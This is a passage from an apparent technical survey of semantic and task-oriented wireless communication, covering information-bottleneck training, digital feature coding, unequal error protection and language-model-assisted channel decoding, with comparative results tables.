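The first term rewards information about the answer, and the second penalizes all information about the input, whether or not it is useful. β sets the penalty per bit.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat or a dog, with equal probability, in front of one of eight equally likely backgrounds, and the task is to name the animal. The table gives the value of the objective for four possible signals over a perfect link, with β = 0.1.

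| What the signal keeps | Bits about the answer | Bits about the input | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 1 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Animal only | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Background only | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the animal gives the lowest value. If β were above 1, sending nothing would be best, because each bit sent would raise the value by more than a correct answer would lower it. Minimizing this value is the indirect rate-distortion problem from the previous section, with distortion measured as the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the answer.

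For real images, nobody can compute these two terms. They depend on p(y|ẑ), the true probability of each answer given any possible received signal, and on p(ẑ), how often each signal occurs. Shao and colleagues replace p(y|ẑ) with q(y|ẑ), the probabilities that the server's network outputs, and p(ẑ) with q(ẑ), a simple distribution that the designer picks. The result is the variational loss:

L_V = average of [ −log q(y|ẑ) + β × D( p(ẑ|x) ‖ q(ẑ) ) ]

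The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Here it compares p(ẑ|x), the distribution of the received signal for one image, with the generic distribution q(ẑ). With Gaussian noise, p(ẑ|x) is known exactly because it is a bell curve centred on the transmitted values.

Apart from a constant, L_V is an upper bound on the true objective, so minimising it lowers that bound. The constant is the uncertainty about Y before any signal arrives, which training can't change. Replacing p(y|ẑ) with q(y|ẑ) raises the first term by exactly the divergence between the two, and replacing p(ẑ) with q(ẑ) raises the second term by β times the divergence between those. The bound can be loose if the server's network is weak or the designer chooses q(ẑ) badly.

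An encoder could send less information without using fewer symbols, by spreading a few bits over all 64 of its outputs. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues choose a log-uniform q(ẑ), in which every order of magnitude is equally likely. The penalty on each output then depends only on the ratio of the noise variance to the squared transmitted value, and it is smallest when that value is zero. Training therefore drives unneeded outputs to zero, and the designer removes any whose scale factor falls below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in 10 categories, the log-uniform q(ẑ) reached 91.83% accuracy with 21 symbols, compared with 91.18% for the more common Gaussian q(ẑ) with the same number.

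A second version makes the scale factors depend on the noise level, so the device sends more symbols over a poor channel and fewer over a good one. The device always fills the positions in order from the first, so it doesn't need to send the server information about which ones it used.

Shao and colleagues compared the fixed-length method with two others on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each method had 3.25 milliseconds per image at 9,600 symbols per second, which allows 31 symbols. The first alternative used the same network, trained with cross-entropy alone. The second rounded the features to a few bits each and sent them through an idealised error-correcting code that reached the channel's capacity. The table gives accuracy by peak SNR, the highest permitted signal power divided by the noise power.

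| Images and peak SNR | Information bottleneck | Cross-entropy alone | Rounded features, ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 dB | 97.29% | 97.04% | 95.32% |
| MNIST, 25 dB | 98.17% | 97.56% | 97.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 dB | 91.62% | 91.58% | 90.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 dB | 92.04% | 91.72% | 91.65% |

The unsplit classifiers scored 98.64% on MNIST and about 92% on CIFAR-10. Every method came close to these scores, so the differences between methods are small. By the capacity formula that Shao and colleagues use, 31 symbols at 10 dB carry about 42 bits, and separate coding with 42 bits came within one percentage point of the trained system on CIFAR-10. A real code this short would do worse than the ideal one, so the trained system's practical lead is probably larger than the table shows.

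### Amplitudes or bits

These systems mostly send analogue values, with each encoder output directly setting the amplitude of a radio wave. If a feature has the value 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the server typically receives a value between 0.5 and 0.7.

A digital version rounds the feature to one of, say, eight evenly spaced levels and sends that level's number in three bits. The nearest level to 0.6 is 0.71, which is number 110. If all three bits arrive correctly, the only error is the rounding. If the last bit flips, the server reads 111, which is 1.0. If the first bit flips, it reads 010, which is −0.43. Digital values are usually off only by the rounding error but occasionally far off, whereas analogue values are always slightly off.

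Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Digital-SC*, argue for sending bits because analogue values cause problems for existing hardware, protocols and encryption. But bits make training harder because each feature has to be rounded to a fixed level. If a feature moves from 0.60 to 0.61 and still rounds to the same level, the server's answer doesn't change. The gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the encoder gets no signal about how to improve.

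The simplest remedy, the straight-through estimator, applies the real rounding and the real channel on the way forward but ignores both on the way back, as if the server had received exactly what the encoder produced. Shao and Zhang used it in BottleNet++ and found that training still converged as long as the channel didn't damage too many bits. Their digital channel erases bits instead of flipping them, so the server can tell which ones are missing and sets each to halfway between 0 and 1. (Shao and Zhang abbreviate the bit erasure rate as BER, which is easy to mistake for the bit error rate.)

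The trick probably works at low error rates because the average received bit then has a slope close to 1 with respect to the sent bit, so 1 is a reasonable stand-in. If the channel erases a bit b with probability p, the server receives (1 − p)b + p/2 on average. The slope is 1 − p, which is 0.99 at an erasure rate of 1% and 0.85 at 15%. If the channel instead flips the bit with probability p, the average is (1 − p)b + p(1 − b) and the slope is 1 − 2p. This is 0.9 at a bit error rate (BER) of 5% and zero at 50%, where the channel carries no information.

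Guo and colleagues object that training is unstable when the backward pass doesn't match the forward pass. They replace the staircase with a sum of smooth S-shaped curves, 1/(1 + e^(−Tx)), one for each step, and raise the steepness T as training goes on. At T = 1, a curve's slope 0.1 from its centre is about 0.25, so the encoder gets a useful gradient. At T = 100, the slope there is about 0.005, and the curve is almost a step. T grows from 1 to 10 over the first 100 passes through the training data, then jumps to 101 and rises to 300. The levels are also trainable, because features usually follow a bell curve with long tails, and evenly spaced levels would use much of their precision on values that rarely occur.

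### SemanticNN, a codec for a microcontroller

SemanticNN, which Huang and colleagues designed for the STM32 microcontroller described earlier, combines most of these ideas. The device can run only one layer of the classifier, and the encoder follows it with one more convolution and two light operations. The encoder then assigns each value to one of eight learned centres and sends that centre's index in three bits. For MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones, the device's layers and the encoder together need less than 100 KB for weights and less than 400 KB of working memory.

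This fixed-length code keeps errors from spreading, but it would waste bits if some centres were much more common than others, so the training loss includes a penalty that pushes the encoder to use all eight centres equally often. If the encoder does so, each value carries three bits of information, and Huffman coding would save nothing.

The decoder is much larger than the encoder because the server has far more computing power. It takes the current BER as an input along with the damaged features, and uses the BER to reweight its intermediate results. This helps because the BER determines how much the decoder should rely on each received value. At a BER of 0.01%, only about one value in 3,300 is wrong, so the decoder can use each value almost as received. At 5%, one value in seven is wrong, and the surrounding values become a better guide.

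Huang and colleagues train the codec in two stages and leave the original classifier's weights unchanged. In the first stage, which doesn't involve the task, random bit flips damage the compressed features, and the codec learns to reconstruct the originals with the smallest mean squared error. In the second, the loss is a weighted sum of the equal-use penalty, the classification loss and a term based on attribution scores, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer. The attribution term rewards the encoder for sending features that contribute positively. Skipping the first stage lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues don't say how they backpropagate through the bit flips.

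The table compares SemanticNN with sending the raw image or the raw features when the BER varies randomly between 0.01% and 5%. The first three rows give classification accuracy. The last two give mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and naming objects.

| Test | Raw image | Raw features | SemanticNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 (200 categories) | 44.24%, 588 KB | 32.84%, 748 KB | 62.93%, 2.3 KB |
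| CIFAR-100 | 45.43%, 48 KB | 29.32%, 64 KB | 53.96%, 0.75 KB |
| RSI-CB256 (satellite images) | 54.76%, 48 KB | 59.28%, 64 KB | 97.92%, 0.75 KB |
| COCO (object detection) | 0.28, 4.69 MB | 0.48, 1.17 MB | 0.55, 0.037 MB |
| VOC2007 (object detection) | 0.44, 4.69 MB | 0.81, 1.17 MB | 0.80, 0.037 MB |

Much of the gap comes from bit errors in unprotected 32-bit numbers, because neither raw baseline used error correction. At a BER of 1%, a 32-bit number has a 28% chance of containing a wrong bit, and some of those errors multiply it by a huge factor. A 3-bit number has a 3% chance, and an error can change it by at most the distance between the two outermost centres.

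Most of the data reduction in the table comes from the learned compression rather than from tolerating errors. Even at a BER of 5%, an ideal error-correcting code would deliver SemanticNN's 2.3 KB exactly by sending about 3.2 KB, which is still about 180 times less than the raw image.

The compressors DeepCOD and AgileNN are a closer comparison because their fixed-length versions, mentioned earlier, sent about as much data as SemanticNN. SemanticNN's accuracy was 7 to 31 points higher than theirs across two classifiers and three sets of images. A third system, trained for noisy channels like SemanticNN, came close to its accuracy but sent more than ten times as much data.

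### Sending tokens to a large model

Recent systems apply the same method to multimodal language models, which turn an image into a sequence of tokens before they reason about it. Each token is a long list of numbers. Wu and colleagues' system, described earlier, sends the tokens as bits. In *Agent-Native Task-Oriented Communication with Joint Token Compression Coding and Modulation*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead train a network that turns the whole token sequence directly into radio symbols.

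At the sender, a frozen image encoder produces the visual tokens, and a short prompt describing the purpose of the request goes in front of them. A Transformer condenses the prompt and tokens into a single list of numbers, which the radio sends as 2,056 symbols, with two numbers per symbol. At the receiver, another Transformer expands the noisy symbols into a sequence of tokens as long as the original, and a language model processes these along with the question. Both Transformers contain several alternative sub-networks and use the measured SNR to choose among them.

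The training again has two stages. In the first, the original and recovered tokens each go through the same frozen language model. The loss compares the model's internal states at several layers and is lowest when the two sets of states point in the same direction, so it ignores differences between tokens that don't affect how the model processes them. In the second stage, the loss is the cross-entropy of the correct answer, and the training also adapts the language model through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices while the model's own weights stay fixed. Both stages treat the channel's noise as a constant, so the gradient passes straight from the receiver's input to the sender's output.

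The 100 KB photograph from the first section would take 200,000 symbols with 16QAM and no error correction, about 97 times as many as the trained system uses. Xiang and colleagues' text-based system, described earlier, used 4,160 symbols per image. A written description of 1,000 characters takes 2,000 symbols with 16QAM, roughly as many as the trained system.

Xiao and colleagues compared their trained system with one that used text descriptions, in which a multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, described the image and a text-only model answered from the description. They tested both on two sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning, such as whether a scene contains equal numbers of large things and metal spheres. They simulated the channel by tracing radio paths through a model of Munich. The text descriptions did poorly on both sets, probably because a general description rarely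 includes the detail that a particular question needs. The trained system scored highest at every SNR tested. It also remained accurate when a sizeable share of the symbols was lost, while the accuracy of a DeepJSCC system built to reproduce pictures collapsed.

The accuracy comparison favours the trained system in two ways. Its language model received extra training on the test tasks, while the JPEG baseline used LLaVA without any. The JPEG baseline is also described as using 16QAM with no named channel code, and a damaged JPEG file is often unreadable. The trained system's lead at high SNR, in particular, may come from the extra training rather than the link. Running the adapted language model on error-free pictures would separate the effect of the training from that of the link.

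### When use differs from training

A trained system fits the noise, data and task of its training, and a change in any of them can lower its accuracy.

Changes in signal strength are the best studied. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues trained several copies of DeepJSCC, each at a single SNR, and tested them at other SNRs. Image quality fell gradually as the SNR dropped below the training value. It improved for a while as the SNR rose above that value, then levelled off because training had fixed how much detail the encoder discards.

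Training the network over a range of channel conditions, with the current condition as an input, reduces this loss. Shao and Zhang tested three versions of BottleNet++ with ResNet-50. The version whose encoder received the channel quality in both training and use was the most accurate. Accuracy was almost the same when the encoder received the true quality only in training and assumed a fixed value afterwards. An encoder that never received it did noticeably worse. All three lost less than 1% of accuracy as the peak SNR fell from 25 to 10 dB, though the network was split after the last convolutional layer, which leaves little computation after the split. In SemanticNN, one codec trained on varying BERs performed almost as well as codecs trained separately for each BER.

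These inputs require measuring the channel. Shao and colleagues had the sender estimate the noise from eight known symbols, which typically gives an error of about half the true value. With this estimate, their variable-length system did worse than with perfect knowledge, but still better than a DeepJSCC system trained at 20 dB. With no estimate, it only matched that system. Measuring a BER directly takes more known data. Estimating a BER of 1% to within about a fifth takes about 2,500 known bits, which would add 14% to SemanticNN's 2.3 KB message. Most radios can get an estimate with less overhead from the strength of the received signal, but signal strength is a less direct measure of the channel.

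The tests of DeepJSCC, BottleNet++ and the information bottleneck varied the amount of noise much more than its type. Training on independent errors doesn't push a network to spread information widely enough to survive a burst of errors, and these tests don't show how well it would perform during one.

Unfamiliar data can do more harm than noise, as when DeepSC failed on descriptions of aerial photographs. The decoder can also produce text typical of its training data when the signal is unclear. In Xie and colleagues' tests over Rayleigh fading at 18 dB, an older trained text system turned "it is an important step towards equal rights for all passengers" into "it is an essential way towards our principles for democracy". The output is fluent and typical of the training speeches, but it has a different meaning. A conventional system in the same test returned misspelled words instead.

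To adapt DeepSC to a new channel, Xie and colleagues freeze the layers that handle meaning and retrain some of those that handle the radio signal. For new subject matter, they do the reverse. In both cases, they then briefly train the whole network. This saves computing time, but the sender and receiver must switch to the new weights together, because a decoder from one version won't correctly decode signals from another version's encoder.

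A change of task also usually requires new training. SemanticNN's first stage works for any task whose features have the same dimensions, but its second stage is specific to one task. Xiao and colleagues' sender takes the purpose of the request as an input, so one network can serve many questions. However, the device has to know the purpose before it sends, and a later question on a different subject may need a second transmission. Replacing the server's model usually requires retraining as well, because the decoder produces features for the old model's layers. Any vision model can process a compressed picture, so sending one avoids these restrictions.

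## Protecting the bits that matter most

A trained encoder can protect important information by spreading it over several transmitted values, but it is hard to see which information it protects or how much. Unequal error protection makes these choices explicit and uses standard tools. The sender gives the most important bits a strong error-correcting code, more power or a more robust modulation, and gives the rest a weak code or none. Mobile phone networks have done this for speech since the 1990s.

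### Speech bits in classes

GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, turns each 20 milliseconds of speech into 260 bits. Errors in some of these bits spoil the sound, while errors in others are barely audible, so GSM sorts the bits into three classes, as LNTwww's online course describes in *Entire GSM Transmission System*. The 50 most important bits get a 3-bit checksum and an error-correcting code, the next 132 get only the code, and the last 78 get no protection. The code doubles the length of what it protects, so the 260 bits become 456. Coding every bit would bring the total to about 530.

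AMR, the speech format that 3G phones had to support, also sorts its bits by how sensitive they are to errors. Class A holds the most sensitive bits, and a receiver treats a frame as damaged only if class A contains an error (Sjoberg, Westerlund and colleagues, 2007, *RTP Payload Format and File Storage Format for the Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR)*). At the highest data rate, class A has 81 of the frame's 244 bits. At a bit error rate of 10^-3 after correction, about 22% of frames contain an error somewhere, but only 8% contain one in class A. Even a frame with a class A error is worth keeping, because the decoder can use some of its other bits to hide the gap.

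Speech engineers could use a single ranking of bits by importance for all calls because the listener is always human. A receiving model may perform different tasks, such as classifying images or answering questions, so the ranking has to depend on the task.

### Which bits of a number matter

Suppose that a device sends a pixel or a rounded feature as an 8-bit number from 0 to 255. Its bits are worth 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The channel flips each bit independently with probability p. Flipping the bit worth 2^k changes the number by 2^k, which adds 4^k to the squared error. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, upward and downward changes cancel on average when several bits flip, so the contributions simply add up:

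expected squared error = p × (4^0 + 4^1 + … + 4^7) = p(4^8 − 1)/3 = 21,845p

| Bit | Squared error if it flips | Share of the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 75.0% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 18.8% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 4.7% |
| The other five | 341 in total | 1.6% |

The top three bits account for 98.4% of the expected squared error, which is 218 at a BER of 1% without protection. If the sender transmits each of these three bits three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, the number takes 14 bits instead of 8 and the error falls to 9.8. Repeating all eight bits this way takes 24 bits and lowers the error only slightly more, to 6.5.

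Repetition is an inefficient code, however, and the comparison changes with a better one. At a BER of 10%, an ideal code needs about 15.1 transmitted bits to deliver all eight bits exactly. Protecting only the top three takes 10.6, and errors in the other five leave an expected squared error of 34. Discarding the lowest three bits and delivering the top five exactly takes only 9.4 transmitted bits and reduces the expected squared error to 5.25. The advantage of sending less data exactly is in line with the separation theorem.

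Unequal protection is more useful when the sender doesn't know how noisy the channel will be. If the channel turns out better than expected, the unprotected bits arrive intact. If the sender had discarded those bits instead, the receiver could not recover them.

The sensitive bits in floating-point features are the exponent bits. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) proposes stronger protection for such bits in computer memory.

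### Squared error is not task error

Whether an error changes a decision depends on the original value as well as the size of the error. Suppose a controller shuts down a pump when a reading exceeds 100. If the reading is 101, flipping its lowest bit gives 100 and the pump keeps running, although the squared error is only 1. If the reading is 20, flipping the bit worth 64 gives 84. The squared error is 4,096, but the pump correctly keeps running. Similarly, a small change to an image near the boundary between two of a classifier's categories can do more harm than a large change to an image far from that boundary.

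The bits in a token number have no order of importance that would show which ones to protect. *Importance-Aware Source-Channel Coding for Multi-Modal Task-Oriented Semantic Communication* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 32 token numbers describe a picture of a bird. Flipping the lowest bit of the first token changed the area near the wing, and flipping the highest bit changed the head. A standard similarity score fell from 0.598 to 0.541 for the lowest bit and to 0.539 for the highest.

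A designer can create an order of importance among the bits by choosing how to number the tokens. *Recursive Spectral Graph Partitioning Coding for Index Assignment in Semantic Communications* (Roque, Dufrène and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions from bank customers. A model turns each question into 768 numbers, and the sender transmits the index of the nearest of up to 8,192 stored patterns. The first bit of the index divides the patterns into two broadly different groups, the second divides each group again, and the last separates close neighbours.

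When every bit had an error rate of about 1%, this numbering reduced the squared error of the 13-bit version by 15% compared with a standard method for choosing the numbering, but the accuracy of a classifier that sorted the questions into 77 types hardly changed.

### Estimating importance

The most direct way to measure how much a feature matters is to remove it. Zhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Semantic Communications*, divide an image's features into eight groups, set one group at a time to zero and record how much worse the output becomes. They do this once, on a set of validation images, and store the average result with the model. The device then does no extra work, but it uses the same ranking for every image.

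The gradient of the loss with respect to each feature gives a separate ranking for each image and takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. Multiplying a feature's gradient by its value approximates the effect of removing that feature. The backward pass has to go through both halves of a split network, but the device has only one half. In *Importance-Aware Feature Sparsification for Wireless Split Learning* (2026), which deals with training, the device therefore uses scores it received in the previous round. SemanticNN, the microcontroller codec described earlier, uses its attribution scores only during training because they also require the whole network.

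A Transformer's forward pass already computes attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. But Zhan and colleagues note that such general-purpose measures of importance often aren't specific to the task. For example, a network given only the image has no information about whether the user will ask about the car or the sky.

For text, a language model can rank words by importance. *Semantic Importance-Aware Communications Using Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) used rankings from ChatGPT and from BERT to give the important words more transmit power. Both versions beat equal power allocation, but each did best when the model behind its ranking was also used to score the result. This confirms that the power followed the rankings, but not that either ranking suits a real task. Using a remote model is also a practical problem for a phone, which has to send the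 words before it can learn which ones to protect.

*Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery* (Park, Noh and Yang, 2025) uses a spelling corrector instead, which a small device can run. The sender leaves out characters that the receiver can easily restore and spends the saved symbols on error correction. To score a letter, the algorithm removes it and counts the dictionary words that would fit. Only one word fits "summer" without its "e", so the sender can leave that letter out. Characters in a name or number that the corrector can't restore get the highest score.

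### Telling the receiver

The receiver needs to know which bits the sender protected or left out. If Park and colleagues' sender drops 4 of 40 characters, there are 91,390 ways to choose them, and identifying the choice takes 17 bits. Dropping four 7-bit characters saves only 28 bits. In Park and colleagues' method, the sender and receiver therefore agree on a limited set of patterns in advance, and the sender transmits the number of the best one, which takes 6 bits for 64 patterns.

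Images can need more signalling. Ma and colleagues divide a picture into objects and send a map of where each one lies, which adds about 10–30% to the compressed data.

A ranking fixed during training needs no signalling because both ends already have it. A shared rule can also replace signalling when the ranking depends on the data's structure. *Loss-Resilient Wireless Video Token Communication over Block Fading Channels* (2026) spreads the tokens that hold a video's basic structure across many packets, so that one lost packet can't remove them all. The receiver works out their positions from the packet number and a random seed shared with the sender.

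### Creating differences in importance

Unequal protection helps only if some data matters more than the rest, and good compression tends to even out the differences. Ma and colleagues argue that once the sender has compressed each part of an image as far as the task allows, all parts matter almost equally and conventional protection is optimal. Zhan and colleagues found that the eight feature groups of an ordinarily trained network were nearly equal in importance by all four measures they used.

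Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *TokCom-UEP* that some tokens in a compressed image's token sequence matter more than others. They use a rateless code, which can produce as many coded packets as the receiver needs, and include the critical tokens in more of the packets so that the receiver recovers them first.

Zhan and colleagues instead train the network to make some features matter more than others. During training, they cut off the features after a random position and flip more bits in later groups than in earlier ones. The network learns to put the most useful information first, and the first group alone gives over 80% of the full picture quality. The sender then transmits the early groups on the best parts of the channel, with more power and slower modulation, and may drop the last groups.

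The tests used CIFAR-10 images at an average SNR of −6 dB, without an error-correcting code. The table uses the reported gains to compare each method against equal protection on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure of picture quality.

| Network and measure of importance | PSNR compared with equal protection |
|---|---|
| Trained to put important features first | 45% higher |
| Ordinary, removing each group | 16% higher |
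| Ordinary, gradient times value | 13% higher |
| Ordinary, gradients alone | 2% higher |
| Ordinary, gradients and correlations between features | 1% lower |

The choice of ranking measure made a large difference, and ranking by gradients alone was hardly better than not ranking at all. On a good channel, the specially trained network scored 1.3% below the best ordinary one, because the enforced order limits what it can send. The percentages here are of a figure in decibels, so they don't translate directly into error sizes.

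### Adding real error-correcting codes

*Unequal Error Protection for Digital Semantic Communication with Channel Coding* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn how much each bit matters. During training, each of an image's 12,288 bits passes through a simulated channel with its own flip probability. The training loss combines the picture error with a penalty that pushes every flip probability towards 50%, at which a bit carries no information. Training therefore keeps a probability low only where errors would noticeably damage the picture. The designer then treats each learned probability as the highest error rate that the bit can tolerate and picks a channel code to meet it.

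The simplest code repeats each bit only as many times as needed to protect it. It sent slightly fewer than eight bits per data bit on average, at least a third fewer than repeating every bit 12 times, and gave about the same picture quality.

A better version groups bits that need similar protection into blocks and uses LDPC codes or polar codes, which 5G also uses. Long blocks correct errors more efficiently, but every bit in a block gets the protection that the block's most sensitive bit needs. Kim and colleagues prove that splitting a block saves transmitted bits only when the two parts' required error rates differ by more than a threshold. They argue that ordinary data rarely meets this condition, but that the bits of a trained encoder often do because their required error rates can differ by several orders of magnitude.

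In simulations at 0 dB, the grouped version produced better pictures than equal protection with the same number of transmitted bits. On CIFAR-10 it reached a PSNR of 42.2 dB, compared with 29.3 dB when the same codes were assigned to the bits in random order and 20.0 dB in reverse order. So the learned ranking reflects which bits matter to the picture.

The comparison with equal protection is less convincing because the baselines used short blocks. The LDPC baseline used the same blocks of 128 to 1,024 bits, and the polar baseline used blocks of 256 bits, whereas a 5G LDPC block can hold 8,448. According to Kim and colleagues' own analysis, bits that get equal protection should share long blocks, so these baselines were weaker than they needed to be.

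Unlike Kim's and Zhan's teams, Roque and colleagues measured a model's answers. Their test made each bit of the index ten times as likely to flip as the one before it, so about 90% of the errors hit the last bit, which only separates close neighbours. Compared with spreading the same average BER evenly, this raised accuracy, measured relative to error-free accuracy, by up to 1.6 percentage points with 10-bit indices, 3.2 with 12 bits and 8.4 with 13 bits. With other numberings, the unequal error rates made no difference or lowered accuracy.

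But schemes with the same average BER can need different amounts of redundancy or power. The test didn't count either, although in the 13-bit version the first bit's error rate was a trillion times lower than the last bit's. A device that can already turn a question into 768 numbers could also run the small classifier and send only the label.

### SkillCom

SkillCom, the text system introduced earlier, ranks whole pieces of text instead of bits. The sender turns a document or conversation into typed units, such as a piece of evidence for a question or a detail of a hotel booking. Each unit has a relevance score r, an importance score s and a robustness score g, all between 0 and 1, and a cost κ in tokens. The sender ranks the units by

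w = α_r r + α_s s + α_g g − α_c κ

where the α values are fixed weights, and sends the highest-ranked units that fit its budget. For one of the two tasks that Fu and colleagues tested, the budget was four units, 48 tokens and 300 characters.

The robustness score g also sets how many bits a unit takes on the link. A unit of L bytes takes 8L(2 − g)/R bits, where R is the code rate, so a fragile unit gets up to twice as many bits as a robust one of the same length. The extra bits make the fragile unit more likely to be lost, because the code can't correct errors and a longer unit is more likely to contain one. At 7 dB, lowering g from 1 to 0 raises the loss rate of a 50-character unit from 46% to 71%.

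Fu and colleagues compared SkillCom with a system that condenses the source into a single block of text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, and MultiWOZ requires the model to track what a customer wants during a conversation. F1 measures how well the words or details in an answer match the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows the best SkillCom version for each task at 7 dB.

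| Measure | Single block | SkillCom |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, answers exactly right | 42% | 56% |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, tokens sent | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| MultiWOZ, all details right | 2% | 8% |
| MultiWOZ, F1 on individual details | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| MultiWOZ, tokens sent | 26.8 | 15.9 |

Each figure comes from 100 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. On HotpotQA, ignoring the channel when choosing units lowered F1 from 0.68 to 0.48, the largest loss from removing any one component. On MultiWOZ, the same change made almost no difference. The version that did best on HotpotQA removes repeated information aggressively, and it scored only 0.25 on MultiWOZ details. A ranking that suits one task can therefore discard information required for another.

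Sending less text probably explains much of the gain. At four characters per token, a packet holding 6.8 tokens would be lost 28% of the time, even with the top robustness score, compared with 69% for one holding 24 tokens. Splitting the text also keeps one error from destroying all of it.

Both advantages depend on a link that can't correct errors. At 7 dB, an 800-bit packet has 0.6 wrong bits on average, and an ordinary error-correcting code at SkillCom's rate of one half would almost always repair them. The same code would still have plenty of margin at 4 dB, the lowest SNR Fu and colleagues tested, where the BER before correction is about 1.3%.

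## Repairing errors at the receiver with language and generative models

Unequal protection sets the redundancy before transmission, when nobody knows which bits will fail. The receiver has the damaged message and can try to repair it using a model of what such messages usually contain. Given "a glass of wader", a language model can suggest "water". Such a repair may restore exactly what the sender transmitted, or it may be plausible but wrong, so its value depends on whether the receiver can check it.

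### What a model adds to decoding

A conventional decoder picks the message that best explains the received signal and treats all messages as equally likely. If the probability P(m) of each message m is known, the best choice is the message with the largest value of

P(y | m) × P(m)

where P(y | m) is the chance of receiving the signal y if the sender transmitted m. "Water" and "wader" differ in one bit. Suppose that noise makes the signal three times as likely under "wader", but a language model rates "water" as 10,000 times as likely after "a glass of". The product then favours "water" by about 3,300 to 1.

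A language model can help repair errors only if the transmitted bits still contain patterns. Shannon estimated that English text carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character, while ASCII text normally uses eight. After ideal compression, every bit string would be equally likely and the model could not help. Yue, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications*, therefore favour sending text as token numbers. These take about 4 bits per character, keep much of the language's structure, and confine each error to one token.

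### Three ways to combine a model with a decoder

Yue and colleagues call designs that keep a standard channel code and add a model "semantic error control coding", and they distinguish three arrangements.

A language model can guide the decoder's search for the transmitted codeword. *Semantic Ordered Statistics Decoding* (Yue, Vucetic and Li, 2026) presents Sem-OSD, a decoder for a code that turns each block of eight characters, or 64 bits, into 127 bits. A conventional decoder starts from the 64 most reliable bits and computes the rest of the codeword from them. It then tries flipping a few of the 64 at a time and keeps the candidate that best fits the received signal. Sem-OSD includes the language model's predictions when it calculates each bit's reliability. It also tries replacing whole characters with the model's next-best guesses, which helps when a burst of noise damages several neighbouring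 bits. The model bases its predictions on the earlier part of the sentence, which is assumed in the test to have arrived without errors.

*LLM-Viterbi* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for convolutional codes, whose decoders follow many possible messages in parallel. After every five characters, a small language model scores the candidates' opening text, and the decoder keeps only the candidates with the best opening. If the model scored more often, it would have to choose between fragments such as "HE" and "HA". If it scored less often, noise could make the decoder drop the right candidate before the model scored it. *Large Language Model Enabled Semantic Communication Systems* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had earlier applied the same rule without a channel code and reported a gain of about 8 dB at a BER of 10^-3.

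In the second arrangement, the model runs after the channel decoder and repairs what the decoder could not recover. Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Error Correction and Decoding for Short Block Codes*, cut sentences of up to 64 characters into segments and encode each one separately. If one segment fails, the language model BART uses the others as context to fill the gap. However, short codes correct fewer errors than long ones. In one of these tests, which Yue and colleagues also report, above an SNR of about 1.3 dB four short blocks delivered fewer sentences exactly than one long block. At 0 dB, the output's similarity to the original was 0.04 for the long block and 0.70 for the four blocks with repair.

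In the third arrangement, the decoder and the model exchange estimates several times. The decoder passes on its current best text, the model returns a probability for each bit, and the decoder runs again with both. The model can't separate new evidence from what the decoder gave it, so a wrong guess can grow stronger each round. Yue and colleagues suggest giving the model's estimates less weight to limit this.

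### Proposals that the parity checks must confirm

*LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (Park, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses one round of such an exchange. Its LDPC code carries 650 data bits, or 81 characters, in 1,296 transmitted bits, with 648 parity checks. For each bit, the decoder uses a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of the odds that the bit is 0 rather than 1. The sign of this ratio gives the more likely value, and its size gives the confidence.

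1. The decoder runs for up to 50 rounds. If every parity check then comes out even, the block is finished. Otherwise the decoder is usually stuck, often because two wrong bits in the same check cancel out and make the check look correct.
2. The receiver converts the bits to text anyway. In the paper's example, "our interests" comes out as "omy Y.tarests".
3. GPT-3.5-turbo receives the text with the instruction to replace only damaged characters. It returns "my interests", which is right about the second word and wrong about the first.
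4. The answer is one character too short, which would shift every later correction onto the wrong bits. An algorithm developed for comparing protein sequences lines the two texts up again.
5. The receiver applies all the proposed changes and counts the parity checks that fail. It accepts the changes if the count has risen by no more than 10. Otherwise it removes the most harmful change and counts again. The allowance of 10 is there because correcting one of two errors that cancel out makes a check fail that had passed before.
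6. For each bit that the accepted changes flip, if the decoder's confidence was 8 or less, the receiver adds 3 in favour of the new value. This multiplies the odds by about 20, so strong evidence from the signal can still overrule the model.
7. The decoder runs again for up to 50 rounds.

In the example, the receiver rejects "my" and accepts the letters "i", "n" and "e" in "interests". The second decoding pass then recovers the "u" and "r" of "our", which the model got wrong. Across all the tests, each bit that the model directly helped correct led to about four more corrections through the parity checks.

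The simulations used speeches from the European Parliament over a channel with Gaussian noise. At an Eb/N0 of 2.0 dB, the method left 73% fewer wrong bits than the ordinary 50-round decoder, while running the decoder for 100 rounds left 21% fewer. At 1.0 dB, the reduction was 44% with the parity test and 20% without it.

### CL-SEC and the value of the signal

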